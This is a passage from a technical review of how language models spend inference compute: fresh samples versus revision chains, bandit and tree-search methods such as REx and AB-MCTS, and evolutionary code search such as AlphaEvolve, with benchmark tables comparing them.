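Revisions in sequence narrowly beat the same number of independent answers from the same model. Snell and colleagues then tried different ways of dividing a fixed budget. A budget of 128 answers, for example, allows one chain of 128, 16 chains of eight, or 128 separate answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and independent answers usually worked best on hard ones. They suggest that a first answer to an easy question usually takes roughly the right approach and needs only local repairs, while a hard question may need a different approach, which a new chain is more likely to find.

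Selection probably matters here too. Even on a question with a 5% success rate, 128 independent answers include a correct one 99.9% of the time, so revision can hardly help the model find a correct answer to an easy question. But revision can make a larger share of the answers correct, which makes an imperfect scoring model more likely to pick a correct one. With an exact checker, that advantage would disappear, although revision might still reach the first correct answer in fewer calls.

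When the researchers used the best split for each level of difficulty, 64 answers did as well as 256 answers with best-of-K. This fourfold saving doesn't count the answers used to measure difficulty. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels using 2,048 answers to each question, eight times as many as best-of-K used. One version judged difficulty without knowing the correct answers, but it still needed the scoring model's ratings of all 2,048. Snell and colleagues point out that a working system could reuse those answers in its search, but by then it would have exceeded its budget many times over. The fourfold figure is best read as an upper limit on what tuning the split could save in their setting. The next section covers rules that divide the budget during the search, which are meant to get some of that saving without measuring difficulty first.

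### Reasoning models do better with fresh attempts

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. One benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For the fresh attempts, the model produced independent answers and a majority vote chose among them. In the revising runs, the model answered eight times in a row. After each answer, the prompt was either "Please re-answer" or a request to find and fix the problems in its response. The model saw all its earlier answers in some runs and only the latest one in others.

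The other benchmark was LiveCodeBench, with 167 programming-contest problems. Each problem has a few public tests, which the model may see, and many hidden private tests. Among fresh attempts, a program kept the solution that passed the most tests, including the public tests and similar ones that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. In some revision runs, the model saw its errors on the public tests.

Fresh attempts beat revisions on both benchmarks when the number of answers was equal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their lead in coding was largest on the hard problems, which agrees with the earlier finding that hard questions need some new starts. Showing the model only its latest answer worked slightly better than showing it all its answers. On AIME, asking it to look for its own mistakes worked less well than telling it "Please re-answer".

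Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, had already found a similar pattern in five open reasoning models. They used 90 AIME problems from earlier years and made each model continue past its answer up to 40 times by adding "Wait" or "Alternatively". Revisions turned wrong answers into correct ones less than 10% of the time. Two of the models, QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B, made correct answers wrong more often than they fixed wrong ones, so their accuracy fell with further revisions. The other three improved over the first few revisions and then fluctuated.

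### Three possible reasons

Gu and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap: the selection step, the longer prompts, and a lack of exploration.

The fresh attempts' advantage could have come from selection, since a vote or a set of tests chose among them, while the revising runs returned their last answer. When the researchers gave both methods the same selection step, majority voting did not help the revising runs on AIME. In coding, choosing by public and generated tests narrowed the gap, partly because it recovered correct programs that later revisions had broken. With a perfect checker, which makes the success rate equal to coverage, the gap remained, and in coding it grew. The revising runs had therefore found correct answers to fewer problems, which no selection rule can fix.

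To test the effect of longer prompts, they put unrelated code in front of each LiveCodeBench problem and had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve it from scratch. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by a single answer and the percentage solved by the best of eight.

| Tokens of unrelated code | Single answer | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| 4,000 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
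| 16,000 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| 32,000 | 63.2 | 77.8 |

Neither column shows a decline, and the second column varies by only eight problems, so length alone is an unlikely cause. However, unrelated code is easier to ignore than a model's own earlier answer to the same problem, so the test does not show whether the content of the longer prompt does harm. The runs that showed only the latest answer also suggest that length is not the cause, because they did worse than fresh attempts even though their prompts were hardly longer.

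The evidence for a lack of exploration is stronger. Models thought much less when they could see an earlier answer, even though nothing limited their thinking. With all earlier answers in the prompt, their thinking averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Some revisions copied earlier answers. On one LiveCodeBench problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program for its fifth, seventh and eighth answers, although it kept receiving an error from the same public test. On an AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with almost the same faulty argument.

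Gu and colleagues also measured how alike the answers were. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. These are the average similarities between answers to the same problem, using one of the study's two embedding models:

| Model and task | Fresh attempts | Revising the latest answer | Revising with all answers shown |
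|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coding | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, coding | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

Revised answers were more alike than fresh attempts in every row. Some of that similarity is harmless, because a model that is right the first time should keep its answer, but the averages don't separate those cases from repeated mistakes.

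Another experiment links similarity to success more directly. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a chain of revisions on each coding problem, then drew several independent answers from the end of the chain. A single answer was more likely to be correct when the model had seen more of its earlier answers. But drawing more answers from the end of a chain brought little improvement, and with enough draws, fresh attempts did better. The nine-plan example at the start of the report shows the same trade-off.

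But repetition isn't the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues found that two of the models kept a wrong first answer at least 70% of the time. QwQ kept one only 32% of the time, yet it was one of the two models whose accuracy fell. Most of its changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise, while Gu and colleagues used ordinary reasoning models. Those models already check and correct their work while reasoning, so the errors left in the final answer may be the ones they cannot detect.

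*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can reduce repetition. It uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When an answer is wrong, the model is told so and tries again. Each attempt has its own reward, so a retry that repeats the wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct retry doesn't earn credit for the failed attempt before it. During training, the share of retries that exactly repeated the failed answer fell to almost zero for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, and fell less for a smaller model. The training was mainly meant to improve first attempts, which it did. The study does not compare retries with fresh attempts before and after training, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement is due to training.

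The content of the feedback matters at least as much. "Please re-answer" doesn't indicate whether the last answer was wrong, so it is reasonable for a model to repeat an answer that seemed right. Gu and colleagues tested much better feedback by showing the model its errors on the private tests as well as the public ones. Revisions then caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1-Distill-14B, but not for R1-Distill-7B, and on hard problems fresh attempts still did as well or better. No real contest would provide that feedback, but a planner with an exact checker has it for every plan, so this test is the most relevant to planning.

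Even just telling a model that its answer is wrong can help. Dao and colleagues compared two ways of sampling from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which apparently had not been trained to retry, on AIME 2025. The first drew independent answers. The second drew half as many first answers and, after each failure, told the model that its answer was wrong and that it should try something else, then drew one retry. Fresh attempts did slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets, retrying matched the coverage of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers.

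This gives a rough estimate of how much better the retries were. On a hard problem, two fresh answers succeed with probability of about 2p, and a first answer followed by a retry succeeds with probability of about p + r. If retrying needs 1.7 times fewer answers, then p + r = 1.7 × 2p, and r is about 2.4 times p, well above the break-even point of r = p. At small budgets, easier problems decide the result, and a fresh answer already has a good chance of solving those, so a retry adds less.

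Lucky guesses weaken this comparison, especially on AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 2,048 tries 87% of the time. Some of the coverage at that budget is probably luck, and a prompt that discourages repeated answers also spreads the guesses more widely. The 1.7 might be smaller on problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as itineraries.

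Studies also measure the budget in different units. Gu and colleagues count answers. Their revised answers involved much less thinking than fresh ones, so eight revisions used fewer generated tokens than eight fresh attempts, and a comparison at equal tokens would have been more favorable to revision. It might not have changed the result, because Zeng and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of generated tokens, and fresh attempts still had clearly higher coverage for both models they tested. Snell and colleagues also count answers, but in their study this favors revision, because the count leaves out the computation needed to process up to four earlier answers in each revision prompt.

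The benefit of fresh attempts also depends on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at the UK's AI Security Institute. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, with or without being told which were correct. They compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that need only a written answer, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam. It helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as editing the files of a software project. In those tasks, a fresh attempt discards the files the model has already explored and repaired.

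Telling the model whether its submission was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. To limit repetition, the researchers ended a run when another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

### Summarizing drafts before revising

A long chain of revisions is slow, so Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, tested a method that keeps the chain short by learning from several drafts at once. It is called Parallel-Distill-Refine, or PDR, and works as follows:

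1. The model writes several drafts in parallel.
2. It reduces them to a short text. This can be a summary of where the drafts agree and disagree, or simply the few drafts that the model rates highest.
3. It writes the next round of drafts with only this text and the problem in the prompt.
4. After the last round, it writes one final answer.

One setting used rounds of 16, 8 and 4 drafts. Each round has a new summary with a fixed maximum length, so the prompt doesn't keep growing as it does in a long conversation.

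Madaan and colleagues count both total tokens, which include every draft, and sequential tokens, which include only those on the path to the final answer and roughly measure waiting time. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems that OpenAI's o3-mini solved with about 49,000 sequential tokens per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Revising a single answer | 81.5 | 77.1 |
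| PDR | 86.7 | 82.9 |

PDR wins clearly, but it also uses many more tokens in total. The table doesn't count the drafts outside the final path. The researchers also compared the methods at an equal total of 442,000 tokens on AIME 2024, apparently with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PDR solved 90.6%, and 17 rounds of revising one answer solved 90.4%. With 30 problems and 16 runs of each, the difference is one answer in 480. PDR's advantage was in time, because its final path had only 172,000 tokens.

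Over the full range of settings, revising a single answer did better at equal total tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and PDR did better for o3-mini. PDR's advantage in real waiting time would also be somewhat smaller than its advantage in sequential tokens, because a round can't end until its slowest draft is finished, and that draft may not be on the final path.

A summary can pass on mistakes as well as good ideas. When Madaan and colleagues allowed only wrong drafts into the next prompt, accuracy dropped sharply, more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correct drafts can also get lost. On one difficult problem, 3 of the 32 drafts in the first round were correct, but only 3 of 16 runs ended with the correct answer. An exact checker would have picked out a correct draft after the first round, so PDR is most useful when no such checker exists. The main comparisons also lack a majority vote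 over the same number of drafts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the later rounds and how much from having many drafts.

Training on the procedure also helped here. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, either on single long answers or on a mixture of those and one-round PDR. When tested with PDR, the model trained on the mixture scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 and 67.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 75.8% and 65.8% for the model trained only on long answers. Both runs had 800 training steps, but the mixed one used 288 processors instead of 80, so extra computation may explain some of the gain.

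### Varying the idea before the code

If revisions fail because they stay too close to an earlier answer, another remedy is to make the fresh attempts more varied. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, found that repeated attempts at a programming problem often differed only in small details of the code. They had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. The success rates for individual ideas tended toward 0% or 100%. Success therefore depended mostly on the idea, and writing more programs from a bad idea rarely helped.

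Their method, PlanSearch, varies the idea before writing any code. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as a property of the input that a program could exploit. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, and the model derives further observations from each combination. The model then turns each resulting set into a solution in words, criticizes that solution to produce an alternative, and translates both into code. The observations don't have to be correct, because their purpose is to make the model try different approaches. For a trip, the equivalent might be to choose several orders of cities before filling in the flights and dates.

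With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, a single ordinary attempt solved 40.3% of the problems. Coverage after 200 attempts was 55.6% with repeated sampling, 70.2% when the model wrote one idea before each program, and 77.0% with PlanSearch. PlanSearch uses more tokens per program, but it still performed better at equal compute once the budget was large enough.

They also measured diversity as the share of program pairs that a language model judged to use different ideas. Methods and models with higher diversity gained more from extra attempts. Diversity is a drawback when there are few attempts, because it makes any particular idea less likely to appear, including the best one. A single PlanSearch program was often less likely to work than an ordinary attempt, and the difference was especially noticeable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filtering by the public tests recovered much of the loss. With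 that filter, 20 submissions achieved the same coverage as 200 without it.

The gain almost disappeared with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Its coverage after 200 attempts was 90.8% with repeated sampling and 91.3% with PlanSearch. Coverage that high left less room for improvement, and o1-mini may already have been trying out different ideas in its reasoning before it wrote code.

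## Choosing at each step between a new candidate and a revision

The best split between new candidates and revisions varies from problem to problem, and Snell and colleagues needed about two thousand answers per question to find it in advance. A program can instead decide during the search, choosing after each score whether the next call should start a new candidate or revise an earlier one, and which one to revise. K and T then depend on the scores, so nobody has to set them.

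On coding problems, choosing at each step between a new candidate and a revision has rarely gained more than three percentage points over the best fixed method. The more dependable benefit is that the user doesn't have to know beforehand which fixed method suits the problem.

### Bandits and Thompson sampling

The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler has a limited number of pulls and several machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Pulling the machine with the best record so far is exploitation, and trying another one to learn more about it is exploration. The gambler needs a mix of the two, since exploiting alone may mean staying with a machine that was lucky early, and exploring alone wastes pulls on bad machines.

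Thompson sampling balances the two by keeping a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate. At each step, a program draws one random number from each distribution, pulls the machine with the highest number, and updates that machine's distribution with the result. The chance of pulling a machine therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

The usual choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a+b). Under Beta(1, 1), all payout rates are equally likely. Each payout adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Suppose machine A has paid out on three of four pulls and machine B is untried. A's distribution is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67, and B's is Beta(1, 1). B's random number is higher a third of the time. If B is pulled and fails, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 2), and its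 chance of being picked next drops to one in seven.

### REx: every program is a slot machine

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, applied this to programs. Each program is treated as a slot machine. Pulling it means asking the language model to revise that program, with a failed test in the prompt, and the pull succeeds if the revision passes every test. Each failed pull adds a machine, because the new program can be revised too.

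Their method, REx, gives each program's chance of a successful revision the distribution

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1−h) + N)

where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed revisions made from it, and C sets how much the tests count. The mean is

(1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

(The paper prints 2C instead of C in this denominator, which doesn't match its own distribution.)

With C = 20, a first program that passes 80% of the tests starts with the distribution Beta(17, 5), and each failed revision adds 1 to the second parameter. A second program that passes 50% and has no failed revisions has the distribution Beta(11, 11), with a mean of 0.50.

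| Failed revisions of the first program | Its mean | Chance that REx prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 77% |

REx therefore abandons the first program gradually. The means cross after 0.6 × C failures, so a larger C makes REx spend more revisions on programs that pass many tests. The means greatly overestimate the chance of success, since a program that passes 80% of the tests does not have a 77% chance of being fixed in one revision. REx uses them only to choose between programs.

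REx treats a fresh start as a revision of a blank program, with the distribution Beta(1, 1 + N). The mean of this distribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after eight failed fresh starts (N = 8). REx therefore uses most of its calls for revisions once any program passes a good share of the tests.

Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on programming contests, visual puzzles, and loop invariants (the logical statements needed to prove a program correct). They compared it with always revising the best program, with breadth-first search, and with revising a fixed number of initial programs in turn. REx needed about half as many calls to the model on the hardest contest problems, and between a half and a fifth as many on loop invariants. It saved no calls on introductory contest problems. By the end of the budget, usually 300 calls, REx had typically solved only modestly more problems than the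 alternatives. Revising a fixed number of programs did nearly as well on the hardest contest problems and the puzzles.

### AB-MCTS: a tree that can branch anywhere

REx counts a revision as a failure for its parent even if the revision raises the share of tests passed from 50% to 90%. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, presents AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), which learns from the scores themselves.

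The search builds a tree. The root is the task, and every other node is a complete answer with a score, usually between 0 and 1. An answer directly below the root is a fresh attempt, and an answer below another answer is a revision of it. Every node also has an extra child called GEN, which stands for generating one more answer from that node. Each iteration adds one answer:

1. The search starts at the root and considers its options there, which are GEN and each existing branch.
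2. For each option, a statistical model predicts the score of the answer that would result. The search draws one random score from each prediction and follows the highest.
3. If GEN wins, the search stops at the current node. Otherwise it moves to the first answer in the winning branch and repeats step 2 there. It also stops if it reaches an answer that has no revisions yet.
4. The language model writes a new answer from the node where the search stopped. At the root this is a fresh attempt, and anywhere else it is a revision, with feedback in the prompt.
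5. A program scores the new answer and adds the score to the records of the nodes above it. This is the score backup, and it makes a branch more attractive when its revisions turn out well.

When the budget runs out, the program returns one of the answers, normally the one with the highest score.

Best-of-K and a single chain of revisions are the two extremes of this procedure. If the search chooses GEN at the root every time, it generates every answer from scratch and the final step picks the best. If it always moves down to the newest answer, it produces one long chain of revisions. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search lies in between, but it gives each node a fixed number of children and can't add more later.

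### Predicting the score of an answer that does not exist yet

GEN is the hardest option to predict because a new branch has no scores of its own. The two variants of AB-MCTS handle this differently.

The mixed-model variant, AB-MCTS-M, borrows information from the existing branches. It assumes that a new answer in branch j has the score

r = α_j + σ_y·ε, with α_j = μ + σ_α·ε_j

Here α_j is the typical score in branch j, μ is the average over all possible branches, and each ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. σ_α is the spread between branches, and σ_y is the spread within a branch. For GEN, the program draws a new α from the bell curve around μ.

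As a result, GEN is more attractive when the branches differ a lot. Suppose μ is 0.5, σ_y is 0.1, and the best branch has a typical score of 0.7. A score drawn at random for GEN beats one drawn for that branch 12% of the time if σ_α is 0.1, and 27% of the time if σ_α is 0.3, because a new branch might then be much better than the existing ones. The program must re-estimate all these quantities at every node it passes, using a slow simulation method.

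The aggregated variant, AB-MCTS-A, needs only simple arithmetic. At each node, it groups the existing branches under a second extra node, CONT, which stands for continuing with one of them. The search first chooses between GEN and CONT, and if it chooses CONT, it then chooses a branch. It records each new answer's score at the GEN node that produced the answer and at the answers and CONT nodes above that GEN node, but at no other GEN node. The root's GEN node therefore holds the scores of fresh attempts, and its CONT node holds the scores of revisions.

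One version of AB-MCTS-A uses normal distributions and another uses Beta distributions. The Beta version starts at Beta(0.5, 0.5), then adds each score r to the first parameter and 1−r to the second. If three new answers scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, GEN would have Beta(1.4, 2.6), with a mean of 0.35. If two revisions scored 0.6 and 0.8, CONT would have Beta(1.9, 1.1), with a mean of 0.63. With these distributions, the search would choose to revise about four times out of five.

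### What adaptation gained at 128 calls

Inoue and colleagues gave each method 128 calls per problem. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContest, another set of programming-contest problems, they scored candidates on the public tests during the search and judged the final answers on the hidden tests. In ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the model writes a program for a rule that transforms colored grids. The search score was the share of example grids transformed correctly, and each method could submit two final answers. Ordinary tree search used five children per node. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three or five runs.

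| Benchmark and model | Fresh answers only | One chain of revisions | Ordinary tree search | AB-MCTS (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.7–39.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 41–42 | 43.2 | 42.3–43.0 |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 40.2–40.6 |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.8 | 43.4–44.8 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 12.3–14.0 |
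| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 16.0–18.3 |

The best version of AB-MCTS beat every other method in three of the six rows, by 1.0 to 2.7 points, and lost in the other three by 0.2 to 1.0 points. These figures slightly overstate its performance because the best of its three versions was chosen after the results were known.

The case for AB-MCTS is that it was never far behind the best method, while every other method did badly in at least one comparison. With GPT-4o, a single chain of revisions scored ten points lower than AB-MCTS on CodeContest, and ordinary tree search scored at least three points lower on ARC-AGI.

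Adaptation gained nothing on ARC-AGI at this budget. Fresh answers did best with both models, perhaps because a program built on the wrong rule is a poor starting point for a revision. When Inoue and colleagues extended the budget to 512 calls with DeepSeek-V3, the results from fresh answers began to level off, while AB-MCTS kept improving and overtook them.

They also ran AB-MCTS-M with GPT-4o on three machine-learning competitions from the MLE-Bench benchmark. It came first in two and second in the third, but only one lead was clear, with an error of 0.38 against 0.45 for the next best method. Each method had one run per competition, so much of this could be luck.

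Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. With 250 calls to OpenAI's o4-mini, AB-MCTS found a correct program for 27.5% of the puzzles, compared with 23% when every call generated a new answer. The gap is about five puzzles and became noticeable only after about 50 calls. A version that also used Thompson sampling to choose between three language models found correct programs for over 30%. These figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the generated programs was correct. When a simple rule picked two final answers per puzzle, the version with three models solved only 19.2%.

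### The same repairs for every method

Comparisons between search methods are noisy because each run produces different programs. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) removed that noise by generating all the programs first. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B proposed three edits to each faulty program, then three edits to each result, and so on for four levels, giving up to 120 revisions per tree. Every search method used the same 5,001 trees and learned a revision's test results only when it chose that revision. Each tree contained at least one fix. The table shows how much searching each method needed, on average, to find its first fix.

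| How the method chose the next revision | Revisions | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.5 | 19,000 |
| Program with the highest pass rate | 17.0 | 17,200 |
| Breadth-first | 17.1 | 22,400 |
| REx | 14.9 | 17,000 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 | 18,100 |
| CodeTriage | 11.5 | 15,000 |

AB-MCTS needed 12% fewer revisions than random choice, and REx needed 10% fewer. REx used fewer tokens than AB-MCTS, though always revising the program with the highest pass rate used only 1% more than REx. Some of the reduction in revisions may not come from Thompson sampling, because REx and AB-MCTS also took each program's edits in the order in which Qwen had listed them, and random choice did not. This order helped in a separate test, where a small network that ranked edits needed 16.8 revisions when it used only numbers such as the pass rate, and 14.5 when it was also given the order.

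The test is somewhat unfair to AB-MCTS. Each tree starts from one faulty program and allows three revisions per program, so no method can start over with a new program or keep adding branches. The test therefore measures only how well a method chooses between revisions, which is half of what AB-MCTS was designed to do.

CodeTriage, Sharony and colleagues' own method, uses a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and the description of a proposed edit, then predicts how many revisions a fix would take if the search made that edit. The edit's priority is the average of the predicted chances of a fix within one step, two steps and so on, up to the number of levels left. For example, an edit with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has the same priority as one with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, because its higher chance of a fix within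 one step offsets its lower chance within three.

Most of the useful information was in the text. When Sharony and colleagues removed the text and retrained the model on numbers such as the pass rate, the average number of revisions on their validation trees rose from 11.8 to 17.1, about the same as for random choice. Two programs can pass the same number of tests when one has a single small mistake and the other has several that interact.

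The advantage was much smaller on average across eleven other repair models. CodeTriage fixed 84.8% of the programs within 16 revisions, and REx and AB-MCTS each fixed 83.8%. The first revision already fixed 49% of them, so any search method had less left to improve.

### Searching for fast GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. *AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) searches for kernels that give correct results and run as fast as possible. This task suits an adaptive search because a correct kernel can nearly always be made faster, so the scores remain informative long after the search finds its first correct kernel.

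AdaExplore also grows a tree, but it chooses between options without random draws. It adds a bonus to each option's value, and the bonus is larger for options it has tried less:

existing child: Q + c·√(ln N / n)

new child: Q_max + c′·√(ln N) / m

Q is the child's value, n is the child's visit count, and N is the parent's visit count. The parent has m children so far, Q_max is the value of the best one, and c and c′ are settings. If c and c′ are equal, a new child ranks above the best existing child once that child has had more than m² visits. A node with three children would therefore not get a fourth until its best child has had at least ten visits.

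AdaExplore also has an option between revising and starting afresh, called a large step. A small step patches the current kernel, with the recent edits and errors in the prompt. A large step leaves out that history and has the model write a kernel with a different structure, using a few good kernels from earlier in the search as examples. Large steps are meant to prevent the near-copies that long chains of revisions tend to produce.

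Before the search, the model attempts other kernel tasks, and its recurring errors become a list of rules for later prompts. These rules account for part of the gain. On tasks that combine a few simple operations, GPT-5-mini's best kernel after 50 fresh attempts averaged 1.69 times the speed of the standard PyTorch version without the rules and 2.12 times with them. After a chain of 50 revisions, it averaged 1.96 times without the rules and 2.59 times with them. AdaExplore reached 3.11 times, but in 100 steps, so the tree search does not account for all of the difference between 2.59 and 3.11. On larger tasks, AdaExplore reached 1.62 times in 100 steps, compared with 1.29 for a chain of 50 revisions without the rules and 0.97 for 50 fresh attempts. Du and colleagues report that AdaExplore's advantage grew with the budget.

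### What adaptive search costs

The main drawback of adaptive search is the wait, because each call must be scored before the next can be chosen. If each call takes 30 seconds, 128 fresh answers drawn in parallel can be ready in half a minute, but 128 adaptive steps take 64 minutes. Slow scoring lengthens the wait. In the machine-learning competitions, each candidate could run for up to an hour, so 128 of them in sequence could take more than five days.

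Thompson sampling lets a program run some of the calls in parallel. Its choices are random, so the program can make several from the same scores and will usually get a mixture of new attempts and revisions. Running eight calls at a time cuts the 64 minutes to eight, but the later choices in each batch can't use the results of the earlier ones. If a single batch contains all 128 calls, there are no scores to learn from and nothing to revise, so the method becomes best-of-K.

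*TGPR* (2025) avoids the wait by using the tree only in training. Thompson sampling picks which programs to revise, and the results become training examples. The trained model then answers in a single attempt.

Adaptive methods replace K and T with other settings, which may be easier to choose. Inoue and colleagues used the same starting assumptions on every benchmark. Tang and colleagues recommend C = 20 for REx. That setting ranked between first and fourth among all the methods and settings on their harder sets of problems, but eleventh on the introductory ones. Sharony and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 40 on their trees and chose 10. AdaExplore has more settings, including the two bonus constants, the amount of history in each prompt and the number of example kernels.

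These methods also need a score that distinguishes a nearly correct candidate from a hopeless one. If the checker gave REx only a yes or no, every failed program would have h = 0 and, at C = 20, a mean of 1/22 before its first revision. The blank program's mean is 1/(2 + N), which stays above 1/22 until 20 fresh attempts have failed. REx would therefore behave much like best-of-K at first, and afterwards would favor some failed programs over others only because it had revised them less often. Scoring itineraries and schedules by the number of constraints they break would avoid this problem, but none of these studies tested adaptive search on such plans.

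## Searching for algorithms under a fixed budget

A search for a valid trip can stop at the first plan that passes, but a search for a faster algorithm or a better mathematical construction has no such stopping point, because every program that runs gets a score and nobody knows how high the scores can go. Researchers run these searches for hundreds or thousands of candidates and have built elaborate systems to manage them. With the same budget, simpler methods often come close to those systems, although plain sampling tends to level off sooner. One way to handle this is to sample first and start refining when the best score stops rising.

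### The loop behind FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

Most of these systems share one loop. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. The system picks a few programs from its database, usually favoring good ones, and puts them in a prompt. A language model writes a changed version, the evaluator scores it, and the system may store it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way by evolving one function inside a fixed program. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, can change whole codebases. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps its database varied with islands, which Mind Evolution also uses, or with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. AlphaEvolve's code is not public,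 so most comparisons use open systems such as *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which also rejects new programs that are too similar to stored ones.

Extra rounds of this loop do not always add much. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) searched for prompts instead of programs. A language model read a few examples of a task, such as turning nouns into plurals, and proposed instructions that would produce those answers. A program then scored each instruction by how often a model following it was right. Test results improved with diminishing returns as the number of proposals rose from 4 to 128, and the researchers settled on 50. They also tried further rounds, in which the model wrote variations on the best instructions. The typical instruction improved for about three rounds, but the best one, which is the only one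 used, mostly stayed the same. The standard method omits the extra rounds, although they helped slightly on tasks where the first sample had done worse than human-written instructions.

### Two simple methods at $20 per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. The problems include circle packing, where a program has to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square without overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. In the Heilbronn problem, it has to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Another problem concerns the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Every method used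 Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same brief prompts, with a budget of $20 per problem.

One of the simple methods was best-of-K, with the same prompt each time. The other, conditioned sampling, works like this:

1. The model writes 20 programs from the plain prompt, and the evaluator runs them.
2. For each program in the next generation, the method picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the last one. It adds them to the prompt with their scores.
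3. After ten generations, it starts again from scratch if any money is left.

Conditioned sampling doesn't favor high-scoring parents. The scores affect the search only because the model sees them in the prompt.

| Problem (better direction) | Known before AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-K | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
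| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
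| Kissing number (higher) | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

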